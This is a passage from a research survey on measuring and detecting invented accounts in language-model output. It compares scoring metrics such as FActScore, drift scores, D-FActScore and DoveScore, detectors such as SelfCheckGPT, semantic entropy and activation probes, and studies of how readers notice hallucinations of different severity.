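| Central claim | True | True | False |

Precision is the same for A and B because it ignores order. There are 125,970 ways to arrange 8 false claims among 20 claims, and all of them have a precision of 60%. The false claims are all in a row in only 13 of these arrangements, so B's pattern would be very unlikely if errors fell at random.

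Wei and colleagues' other score, F1@K, does not separate A from B either. It combines precision with recall, which compares the number of supported claims with *K*, the number a reader might want, so a model cannot get a high score with a few safe sentences. According to *HalluLens*, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in one comparison, at 92.8%, but its F1@K was 73.5 when *K* was 64, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. A and B each have 12 supported claims out of 20, so their scores are equal whatever *K* is.

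The drift score of Spataru and colleagues does distinguish A from B. It is based on the split that best separates true claims from later false ones. The scores in the table were calculated with at least three claims on each side of the split. For B, the best split comes after claim 12, with only true claims before it and only false ones after it. For A, it comes after claim 17, where 65% of the claims before the split are true and two of the three after it (67%) are false, so the score is 0.66. Without the three-claim minimum, A would score 0.82, because the best split would come just before its last claim, which is false.

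C scores 0.5, as any wholly false or wholly true text does. A wholly invented text therefore scores lower than one with scattered errors.

The longest run of false claims distinguishes the three biographies, but a much shorter text with eight claims, all false, would have the same longest run as B. The length of a run also doesn't show whether its claims depend on one another. The last eight claims in B could be separate mistakes about prizes and relatives, or they could describe one expedition that never took place.

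Runs are also very sensitive to labelling errors, because a single wrong label in the middle of C would cut its longest run in half. BAFE agreed with the annotators on 89.31% of claims. If a method labels claims correctly at that rate and its errors are independent, it will label all 20 claims in C as false only about 10% of the time. At SAFE's rate of agreement, this falls to about 3%, and at FActScore's to less than 0.1%. These figures are rough, because a method may be better or worse at recognising false claims than at labelling claims in general.

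No single number is enough to tell the three texts apart. Checking the central claim separates C from the other two, and either the drift score or the longest run then separates A from B. Precision still shows how much of each text is false. For a text like B, someone also has to read the false stretch to see whether it has a central claim of its own, as the account of an expedition would.

The central claim needs its own check because the other measures can't show whether it is true. Suppose a biography of a botanist who never lived makes 8 false claims about him and 12 true ones about his supposed university and the plants he studied. If the true and false claims came in the same order as in text A, the two texts would have identical precision, drift scores and runs.

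FActScore and *OpenFActScore* weight all claims equally. One could instead give the central claim more weight. If it counted as much as ten ordinary claims, A would score 72% and the imaginary botanist 41%. But a biography of a real person with only two other true claims would also score 41%. The weighted score would still not distinguish between two different failures, and someone would have to choose the weight.

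Averaging over many texts loses even more information. A model with an average precision of 60% may have written ten biographies like A, or six that are entirely true and four that are entirely invented. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, but these averages do not show which kind of failure caused the drop. They also leave out responses in which the model abstained. If a model that wrote six true biographies and four invented ones had declined to write the invented ones, its average would have been 100%.

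### True claims about a person who never existed

Precision can also be wrong in the opposite direction, when every claim is true but the text as a whole is false. The merged biographies that Chiang and Lee studied, such as Dick Hanley's, are an example. Their score, D-FActScore, changes one part of the usual formula:

$$D(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[\,a\text{ is supported by }C_i\,]$$

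Here *A<sub>y,i</sub>* is the group of claims that seem to be about person *i*, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the Wikipedia page of the best-matching real person. Under FActScore, support from any page in the source would count.

Three annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models that are now old. They also counted how many people a reader would think each biography described, and how many real people its claims came from:

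| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B (chat) | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary score but lower on the new one. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama being good at copying sentences from the retrieved pages but worse at keeping track of whom they were about. ChatGPT usually separated people who shared a name. Mentioning several people is harmless if the reader can tell them apart. One biography in the study described two men called Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Latter-day Saint church and a congressman from Pennsylvania, and got 87% on both scores.

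An automatic version, which uses GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, ranked the three models in the same order on D-FActScore as the human evaluation but underestimated the problem, finding a gap of 8.9 points between Llama's two scores where the human evaluation found 16.4. A larger model hardly helped with merging, since Llama 2 70B scored less than three points higher than the 13B version in the automatic tests.

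Finding the real person who matches a text comes close to checking its central claim. But D-FActScore picks the best match and has no step for cases where nobody matches. A biography of someone who never lived would get a low score, as would a very inaccurate biography of a real person.

The score also ignores the connections between claims, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge. Their example is a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true and only the "because" is false, but splitting the sentence into atomic claims removes the "because".

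### True events in a misleading order

A text can imply a false cause by changing the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example. In the true version, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version describes the same events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

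They made a benchmark of such texts, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. The degree of shuffling is the share of all pairs of events that are in the wrong order:

$$\text{Shuffle}=\frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

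Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a value of 0.1. Each summary has four misleading versions, ranging from easy (a value of 0.80 to 0.90) to very hard (0.05 to 0.15). In a sample of 200 misleading texts, human checkers found that at least 96% had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the events intact.

Zheng and colleagues then tested how often a scoring method gives a faithful summary a higher score than a misleading one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini achieved 64.23% when it compared the whole summary with the source.

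Their own method, DoveScore, checks individual claims and also the order of events:

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

*S<sub>E</sub>* is the share of event claims that are correct, *S<sub>D</sub>* is the share of description claims that are correct, and *α* is the proportion of claims about events. *S<sub>EO</sub>* is one minus the degree of shuffling among the correct events. DoveScore achieved 65.25%, nearly 15 points more than FActScore with the same underlying model. This is good evidence that splitting a text into separate claims discards useful information, but DoveScore was only one point better than having GPT-4o-mini read the whole text.

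On the hardest texts, DoveScore achieved 57.87%, slightly below the 59.24% that Qwen3-32B achieved by reading the whole summary. The formula may be part of the reason. If one pair of events in ten is in the wrong order, *S<sub>EO</sub>* is still 0.9, and a few mistakes in checking the claims could easily hide such a small penalty.

All the texts are about fiction, and "true" means faithful to the source. The judges were modest models from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones may do better. Most of these misleading texts aren't invented accounts, because within the story the people exist and the events happened. A text would become an invented account if its false cause were the main point and its other claims relied on that cause.

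DoveScore would not distinguish biography A from biography B either. It compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source and ignores where the false ones are.

### Comparing networks instead of sentences

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) proposes comparing whole networks of information. He defines structural hallucination as text that misrepresents how the parts of a field are related, even if its individual statements are believable or correct. For example, an essay might describe two publications accurately but wrongly present one as a reply to the other.

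The method turns the model's output into a graph, with concepts, people or publications as nodes and their relations as links. It then compares this graph with one from a trusted source. The fabrication rate is the share of the model's nodes that are missing from the reference:

$$\text{fabrication rate}=\frac{|V_{\text{model}}\setminus V_{\text{ref}}|}{|V_{\text{model}}|}$$

Other measures compare the links and identify the most central nodes in each graph. Boudourides tested GPT-4.1-mini on three kinds of reference material, but compared graphs for only one, *Roget's Thesaurus* of 1911. He asked the model to reconstruct 30 entries from memory, and 94.3% of the nodes in the resulting graph were absent from the reference graph. Yet the two graphs were almost equally clustered, with a modularity of 0.944 for the model's and 0.948 for Roget's.

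Boudourides concludes that the model had learned the form of a thesaurus but not its content. The content was wrong, but the similar form is weak evidence of learning because the request specified it. Each entry had to list nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and cross-references, so almost any set of words would have produced similar clusters.

The second test is closer to biography. The model supplied dates, birthplaces, citizenship, influences and fields of work for 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. It did badly on influences (an F1 score of 0.103, where 1 is perfect), the links a network comparison would need. The published hallucination rates, all above 93%, are harder to interpret. The rate for citizenship is 97.4%, although 58.5% of the answers were correct. Both figures can be right only if the rate is calculated from the wrong answers alone, in which case it does not show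 how often the model was wrong.

In the third test, the model had to list the references of 50 publications on COVID-19. It returned 53 of the 654 references, and none for 36 of the publications. Boudourides treats the missing 91.9% as a structural failure, but leaving a list empty is more like abstaining than inventing references.

These tests used one model and short structured answers, so they don't show how the method would work on long prose. The fabrication rate could also miss the Cummins text. Wigan, Warrington and the Super League all exist and would appear in any good reference graph of rugby league, but the links between Cummins and the clubs are false.

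A graph could still be useful for finding claims that depend on each other, though Boudourides does not test this. In a graph of the biography with the imaginary expedition, the ship and the companions would be connected to the botanist only through the expedition. Removing the expedition would disconnect them from the botanist, whereas removing a wrong prize would leave the rest of the graph connected.

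Several other benchmarks from 2026 also do not score whether one claim depends on another. Jung and Gonen record whether a model abstains, *HalluTruthQA-4K* labels each false stretch separately, and Tang and colleagues rate responses by type of hallucination. A benchmark that scores dependence may exist elsewhere. Researchers could revive the label that Min and colleagues' annotators gave to claims that relied on an unsupported one. Publishing the share of such claims next to the precision score would distinguish a text like the one on Cummins from a text with the same number of unrelated mistakes.

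## How invented accounts are detected

Scoring a long text depends on first identifying its false claims. A person who asks a model about Steve Cummins can't tell from the text which details are false, because they agree with one another. Detectors therefore use evidence from outside the text, such as the model's other answers, its activations or web pages. Researchers have mostly tested them on single sentences, names and short answers, so their performance on whole accounts is partly inferred.

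### Comparing a text with other answers to the same request

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for models that users can only reach through their output. It takes a text and 20 further answers to the same request, which the model writes with more randomness. A checking model then reads each sentence of the text alongside each of the other answers and decides whether that answer supports the sentence. The score for sentence *i* is

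$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

where *N* is the number of other answers, and *x<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup>* is 0 if answer *n* supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. If 4 of the 20 answers support the sentence that Cummins played for Wigan, its score is 0.8. The score for the whole text is the average over its sentences.

The method assumes that a model's answers about a subject will mostly agree if it has information about that subject and vary if it is guessing, so it should detect many invented accounts. A second answer about Cummins might describe him as a winger for Leeds and a third as a rugby union player, so nearly every sentence in the original text would score close to 1. Most answers about Matthew Perry would agree on *Friends* and Ottawa, and only a few sentences would score high. The pattern of scores could therefore help distinguish an invented account from an invented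 detail, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The weakness is that a true detail also scores high if the other answers leave it out. The name of one of Perry's schools could score as high as the false claim that he joined a fraternity.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on their 238 GPT-3 passages. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 100, and guessing scores the percentage of sentences that are of the type being detected. For the last column, they used the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the 20 other answers.

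| Task | Guessing | 20 other answers | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find false sentences | 73.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Find major inaccuracies, leaving out wholly false passages | 29.7 | 53.2 | 65.3 |
| Find true sentences | 27.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |

The published counts imply that 32 of the 238 passages were wholly false, and that these contained 276 of the 761 major inaccuracies. SelfCheckGPT scores about three quarters of the way from guessing to perfect when these passages are included, but only a third of the way when they are excluded. The drop is consistent with wholly false passages being easier to catch, but the test that excludes them is also harder because it requires telling major inaccuracies from minor ones. Neither score measures detection on the 32 passages alone.

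The method works almost as well with four answers as with 20. The correlation between its scores for whole passages and the human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

A better checking model also helps. In *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025), GPT-4o checked the same passages and scored 94.1 for finding false sentences and 75.0 for finding true ones. But GPT-3 wrote the passages, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on text invented by newer models.

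### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also relies on repeated answers, but measures how much their meanings vary. The user asks a model the same question several times. A second step groups the answers by meaning. As *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (2024), a worked guide to the method, explains, two answers belong together if each implies the other. The result is the entropy of the groups:

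$$SE=-\sum_{c}p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked which club Cummins played for:

| Answers | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Wigan", "He played for Wigan", "His club was Wigan" | Wigan | 0.6 |
| "Leeds" | Leeds | 0.2 |
| "It was St Helens" | St Helens | 0.2 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers named the same club and 1.61 if they named five different ones. Without the grouping, the three Wigan answers would count as different because their wording differs.

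High semantic entropy, which means that a model's answers to the same question vary widely in meaning, is a sign that the model may be guessing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions are identical.

When a model answers a question repeatedly to test for an invented account, the choice of question matters. "Which club did Cummins join after Wigan?" contains the first false claim, so the answers may agree simply because few clubs would suit a player with that career. "Who is Steve Cummins?" gives the model nothing invented to build on, so the answers should vary more if the account started from a guess. This follows from how invented details depend on one another, but I would treat it as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

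### Why later false claims can look safer

Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Across four Qwen3 models, there were nearly four times as many of these later false claims as first ones (10,900 against 2,858). A detector based on semantic entropy would therefore give weaker warnings for most of the false claims in these texts than for the first in each run.

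Chakrabarti's explanation that a model becomes confident again once it has committed to a false claim doesn't fit well with how he calculated the entropy. He compared each claim with 25 other answers to the original prompt, all written from the beginning. These answers didn't contain the earlier false claim unless the model happened to invent it again, so confidence gained from that claim could not have made them agree.

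The way he grouped the answers suggests another explanation. A small language model classified each of the 25 answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score was the entropy of those three groups. Suppose a biography names a ship on an invented expedition. If none of the other 25 biographies mentions the expedition, all 25 are neutral about the ship, and the entropy is zero. It would also be zero if all 25 supported the claim. SelfCheckGPT would score the first case 1 and the second 0.

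The averages are low enough for this to be plausible. If 24 answers fall into one group and one into another, the entropy is 0.17, and if the split is 23 and two, it is 0.28. So even the first false claims typically produced little variation between the groups. The published averages don't show whether the largest group was usually the neutral one. They also leave out true claims, so they don't show how many false claims a detector with a fixed threshold would miss.

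Low entropy late in a long text is weak evidence that a claim is true. The more elaborate an invented account becomes, the less likely its details are to appear in other answers.

### Errors that persist

Repeated sampling can't detect an invention if the model repeats it every time. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes. People can still easily mistake low entropy for a sign that an answer is correct. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety gate in hospitals and describes answers that agree in meaning as more trustworthy. Such answers are more trustworthy on average, but the gate would not stop a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

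Invented technical specifications are probably more likely than invented lives to pass a check that compares repeated answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the nonexistent package `dotenv-vault-lite` the options of the real dotenv package, and further answers would probably include many of the same options. Invented answers about Steve Cummins's club would probably vary more, because nothing about his name suggests a particular one.

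Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on persistent errors. They asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions, using up to 30 wordings of each with different instructions and sampling settings. With 10 wordings, 36% of the errors persisted without doubt, and 62% were semantic illusions, which the model corrected in at least one version. An instruction inviting the model to admit when it didn't know reduced the persistent share to 4%, mostly because the model expressed doubt about the others.

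Kim and colleagues then tested detectors that measure uncertainty. On average, seven of these detectors missed persistent errors about as often as errors that a different version could correct (34.2% and 35.6%). But they missed 50.4% of the few errors that persisted even when the model could say "I don't know". This last rate varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

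The first result is less surprising than it seems, because an error can persist without being the same each time. A model might name Wigan, Leeds and St Helens in turn without ever naming a club that Cummins played for. Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation because the answer is never right. So would Farquhar and colleagues, but for a different reason: they use the word for claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The two definitions come apart in other cases:

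| Repeated answers, with no doubt expressed | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Can repeated sampling expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Usually |
| Always wrong, but different | Confabulation | Confabulation | Yes |
| Always wrong in the same way | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | No |

The newer definition has not replaced the older one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, still uses "confabulation" for answers that are arbitrary or that contradict each other between samples. A detector said to "catch confabulations" may therefore catch or miss the errors in the last row, depending on which definition is meant.

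The first row includes the word "usually" because some errors are nearly always the same. In Kim and colleagues' data, Llama answered correctly on only 13% of the wordings of a typical semantic illusion, and Gemma on 17%. Someone who sampled one wording a few times could easily see the same wrong answer every time.

All of these were short questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues' labels would be hard to apply to a package that doesn't exist, because the correct response is to say that it doesn't exist, and their scheme has no separate category for that. Their results are still useful for choosing a detector. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal state were the best at detecting persistent errors, and those that rely on the doubt a model expresses in words were the worst.

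### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates, citations and similar items, which they call entities. The probe calculates a probability for each token as the model writes it:

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

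Here **h**<sub>i</sub> is the list of activations at token *i* from a layer near the end of the network. The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training, and *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. For example, only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong, so a high score on those digits is enough to flag the whole phrase.

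Training a detector requires many labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers on subjects such as science, famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person could be classed as invented.

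To check the labels, the researchers had a human annotator review a sample of 50, and the annotator agreed with 84% of them. They also inserted known errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes therefore learned from imperfect labels, and their test scores rely on the same kind of labels.

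Two kinds of probe took part in the comparison. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. A LoRA probe also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, which improves detection but can slightly change what the model writes. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Long answers (AUC) | Invented entities caught | Short trivia answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
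| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column is for long answers, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities. The probes also did well on medical answers, which were not in their training data. The LoRA probe scored 0.91 on these, compared with only 0.60 for semantic entropy.

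The probes' advantage is much larger for long text than for short answers. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain token entropy beat the linear probe on the trivia questions (0.94 against 0.92). On long text, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind probes trained on long text, however many examples they had. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Kim and colleagues' results to biographies.

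At these rates, a probe's flags are useful warnings, but they don't prove that a detail is invented. Suppose a biography contains 40 names and dates, 10 of them invented. The LoRA probe would catch about seven of the 10 and wrongly flag three of the other 30. If all 40 were invented and the probe worked equally well, it would flag about 29. That many flags would be alarming, but they would not show which false claim the others depend on.

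It might work less well on invented accounts, because many of their details, such as Cummins's clubs, are real, and only their connection with the subject is false. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and name them as the core limit of their approach. But in one legal text, the labelling and the probe picked out the invented detail that something happened at a man's "residence in San Diego", although San Diego is real. The probes also did well on wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain no invented names, so they may detect something more general than entities.

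The test prompts are also a limitation because they mostly concern real subjects, such as well-known people and court cases. The answers therefore probably contain far more invented details than invented accounts. Nobody seems to have tested these probes on biographies of people who never lived.

### Looking up the central claim first

Outside evidence can expose an account that the model invents the same way every time, but checking every atomic claim requires many searches. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches. SAFE runs five searches per claim by default, so it would run 100 on a text with 20 claims.

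For an invented account, it would make more sense to start with the central claim:

1. Identify the claim that most others depend on, such as that a package exists or that a player had a certain career.
2. Look for it in a source that should contain it, such as the package registry or the league's records.
3. If the source contradicts it or has no trace of it, stop, and treat everything that depends on it as unsupported.
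4. If the source confirms it, check the remaining claims against information about that same subject.

A checker that starts with the central claim and spends five searches on it could reject an invented account after 5% of the searches that SAFE would need. This saving is only a calculation, because no published comparison seems to have tested this order. If the central claim is true, the checker still has to examine all the others.

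The SelfCheckGPT scores give some indirect support for checking a person's identity first, although the experiment didn't test that approach. Replacing 20 further answers from the model with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, which usually states who the person is, made little difference to finding false sentences overall. But it raised the score for finding major inaccuracies in partly true passages from 53.2 to 65.3. A short reliable text about the right person can therefore be more useful than many samples.

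Finding a name in a search does not confirm the account attached to it. Steve Cummins is a real rugby player, so a search for his name would find him. A checker needs to look up whether a Great Britain centre of that name played for Wigan and Warrington. To detect a nonexistent software package, searching for the name may be enough, because a public registry lists every package that users can install from it.

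A missing record is also weaker evidence in some fields than in others. If a package isn't in the registry, the install command won't work. But a village schoolteacher may have lived without ever being mentioned on the web, so a checker who finds no record of her can only report that the account is unsupported.

Sometimes the central claim is true and the invented account begins later. A search would confirm that the botanist with the imaginary expedition existed. The checker would then have to repeat the procedure for each self-contained part of the biography, starting by checking whether the expedition took place. Confirming that the ship existed would not be enough, since a model can put a real ship into an invented voyage.

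### Why a second model is a weak witness

A cheaper alternative to searching is to ask another language model whether the account is true. How much its agreement is worth depends on how often it would also agree with a falsehood:

$$\text{odds after agreement}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a second model agrees with 90% of true claims. If it agrees with only 10% of false ones, its agreement raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 90%. If it agrees with 60% of false ones, the chance rises only to 60%.

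A second model is more likely to wrongly agree with an invented account because different models tend to find the same invented details plausible, as the *Shared Imagination* tests suggest. Asking a third and a fourth model adds less evidence than independent checks would, since they are likely to share the same expectations. Agreement is stronger evidence for a detail with thousands of plausible alternatives, such as the full title of a research paper. Asking the second model directly whether something exists can help, but some models accept invented names even then.

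Manakul and colleagues also used a second model, LLaMA 30B, to measure how probable the words in GPT-3's passages were. LLaMA's average probabilities were barely better than guessing at finding false sentences (75.4 against 73.0), while GPT-3's own probabilities reached 83.2. When the researchers used only the least probable word in each sentence, LLaMA's scores for whole passages correlated negatively with the human ratings. The researchers think this is because models write differently, so a model may give a low probability to an ordinary word just because it would have been more likely to produce another. Both models are old, but the problem of telling an unlikely fact from an unlikely phrase is not specific to them.

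A second model is more useful for comparing texts than for supplying facts. In SelfCheckGPT, ChatGPT was slightly better than GPT-3 at comparing GPT-3's answers with one another. This task only requires the checking model to recognise whether one text supports another, so it doesn't need any information about the subject.

Training can also make a second model a better judge. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe from one model on another model's text, its AUC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower. But the training labels came from web searches, so the probes had learned from outside evidence. They also did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model can't recognise some of the true facts in it.

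### Which detector suits which failure

The choice of detection method depends mainly on whether the model would invent the same thing again, and on whether the false part is a name or a connection between real things.

| Failure | Most suitable check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An invented life whose details change between answers | Compare several complete answers, especially on who the person is | True but rarely mentioned details also look doubtful |
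| A nonexistent product that the model describes in the same way each time | Look up the product in a registry or catalogue | Some real things have no public record |
| An invented name or citation in a mostly true text | Use a probe, then search for the flagged items | The probe misses more than a quarter of them |
| A real school, club or fraternity attached to the wrong person | Check the claim against a source about that person | The source may be incomplete |
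| An invented episode in a real person's biography | Look up whether the episode took place before checking its details | A search may confirm real places and ships but not the event |

A user with only a chatbot and a search engine can do all of this except run a probe. For an unfamiliar subject, the most informative first search is for the description that identifies it, because finding nothing casts doubt on nearly every other sentence. For a well-known subject such as Perry, that search would confirm what is already known without checking the fraternity claim, so it is more useful to search for the specific details.

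## Why invented accounts are ranked as critical failures

Checking the central claim first makes sense if a false central claim is the worst error a text can contain. Some researchers grade errors as if it were. Manakul and colleagues penalized an entirely false sentence twice as heavily as a partly false one, and Guerreiro and colleagues reserved the word "hallucination" for translations with little or no connection to their source. But these grades measure how much of a text is false, and a mostly false text can do little harm.

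### Severity scales

People who evaluate text for practical use often grade errors by their consequences instead. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, a blog post from September 2025, describes three severity scales:

| Field | Grades |
|---|---|
| Summaries of medical consultations | Critical, non-critical |
| Tourism | High, medium or low business impact |
| Machine translation (the MQM method) | Major, minor, neutral |

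Reiter's medical example is a summary of a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary falsely says that the patient was vomiting, the error is serious because it could lead to the wrong care. Falsely saying that the patient's wife was vomiting is less serious, because it probably won't affect the patient's care. A count of false claims would treat the two errors alike. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations can be better than one with fewer, as long as fewer of its hallucinations do damage.

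None of the three scales, as Reiter describes them, has a separate grade for invented accounts. The full guidelines may be more detailed, and other scales may have such a grade. But these three do not support ranking invented accounts as critical failures regardless of subject.

Reiter's reasoning also counts against such a ranking, although he doesn't discuss invented accounts. Suppose the summary contains a whole paragraph about an illness the wife never had, with a date of onset, a prescription and a recovery. This invented account would probably do less damage than the single false word "vomiting" in a sentence about the patient.

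Grading by consequences is hard in practice because the grader must know how people will use the text. If the doctor suspects food poisoning, the wife's vomiting could matter a great deal, because she may have eaten the same meal. Someone who scores thousands of biographies for a benchmark can't know who will read them or why, but can still check whether each biography's central claim is true. A ranking based on the structure of the text may therefore be a useful rough substitute.

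### What is left after correction

An editor who removes the false claims from an invented account has almost nothing left. The biography of Matthew Perry contains a false claim about a fraternity but still more or less gives readers what they wanted, while the invented biography of Steve Cummins does not. This is a good reason to count an invented account as a complete failure to answer the question.

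This is a weaker reason to think that an invented account does more harm. Readers who discover that the central claim is false can discard the rest of the text and be about as well off as if the model had declined to answer. But if they discover that Perry never joined the fraternity, they still don't know whether the names of his schools are right.

Spot checks are also more likely to expose an invented account than a single invented detail. Suppose two biographies contain 20 claims each, with one false claim in the first and 18 in the second, and a reader checks three claims from each at random. The reader has a 15% chance of finding the false claim in the first biography, but is certain to find at least one in the second because only two of its claims are true. This assumes that the reader checks the claims against information about the right person.

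Many readers check nothing, of course. For them, the question is which kind of error they are more likely to believe.

### Whether consistency makes a text more believable

A common argument for the ranking is that invented accounts are internally consistent and readers take consistency as a sign of truth. In *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay on hallucination as a form of misinformation, Shao (2025) suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may make hallucinations persuasive. But Shao calls this speculative and asks for experiments to test it.

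Contradictions at least give readers a chance to notice errors. Reiter describes a consultation summary that says both that the patient has no family history of bowel issues and that the patient's father had colon cancer. A reader who knows nothing about the patient can tell that one of these statements must be false. The Cummins text contains no such contradiction to alert readers.

Most invented details, however, are also consistent with the text around them. For example, nothing in Perry's biography conflicts with his joining a fraternity. Consistency therefore makes an invented account harder to recognise than a text full of contradictions, but not obviously harder than one false sentence among true ones.

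The two kinds of text may still gain a reader's trust in different ways. In an invented account, false claims support one another, so the date, the verdict and the length of the sentence may reassure a reader who doubts that the crime happened. An invented detail appears among true claims, and a reader who knows some of them, such as Perry's role in *Friends*, has good reason to trust the text and may extend that trust to the invented claim about a fraternity.

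### An experiment on noticing false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested how well people notice errors of different sizes. They had ChatGPT write correct answers to 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. ChatGPT then rewrote each answer twice, once with a minor hallucination meant to be hard to spot and once with a major one meant to be noticeable. In one example, the correct answer included the colour white. The minor version changed this to a "pale violet hue", and the major version changed it to a brilliant neon green and added that space agencies had kept it secret.

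In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They could also like, dislike or share each answer. Nahar and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as right for a correct answer and a rating of 1 or 2 as right for a false one:

| Answer | Average rating | Judged correctly | Liked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
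| Correct | 3.99 | 72.28% | 71.1% | 15.1% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.21 | 28.56% | 52.1% | 12.3% |
| Major hallucination | 2.43 | 52.94% | 34.2% | 11.4% |

Participants recognised the major hallucinations nearly twice as often as the minor ones, and liked the major ones less. They shared both at about the same rate, with no significant difference.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much worse a noticeable error would have to be to do more damage overall. If *d* is the chance that a reader recognises an error and *H* is the harm it does when the reader doesn't, the expected harm is (1 − *d*)*H*. A major hallucination is then worse than a minor one only if

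$$\frac{H_{\text{major}}}{H_{\text{minor}}}>\frac{1-0.2856}{1-0.5294}\approx 1.52$$

So the major error would need to be about one and a half times as harmful as the minor one. A false claim that someone was convicted of murder easily meets that threshold when compared with a false claim about their fraternity. The true ratio could be different, because this one counts readers who answered "unsure" as not having recognised the error, and they may have been less likely to act on it.

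For about half the participants, every answer also came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. These participants marked 31.76% of minor hallucinations and 57.39% of major ones as inaccurate, compared with 25.28% and 48.39% among those who saw no warning. The warning did not significantly change how people rated correct answers.

The experiment supports the view that small errors are easier to miss, but it applies to invented accounts only by inference. Nahar and colleagues asked for major hallucinations that readers would notice, and unsurprisingly readers noticed them more. Common sense gives readers a reason to doubt a neon-green object or a secret kept by space agencies, but not a Great Britain centre who moved from Wigan to Warrington.

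When asked why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 70.64% of participants mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% mentioned logical errors and 57.52% mentioned a lack of common sense. The Cummins text contains no logical errors and nothing absurd. Most readers couldn't verify some of its claims from memory, but that is also true of an accurate biography of any minor player. Readers might therefore miss an invented account at least as often as they missed the minor hallucinations.

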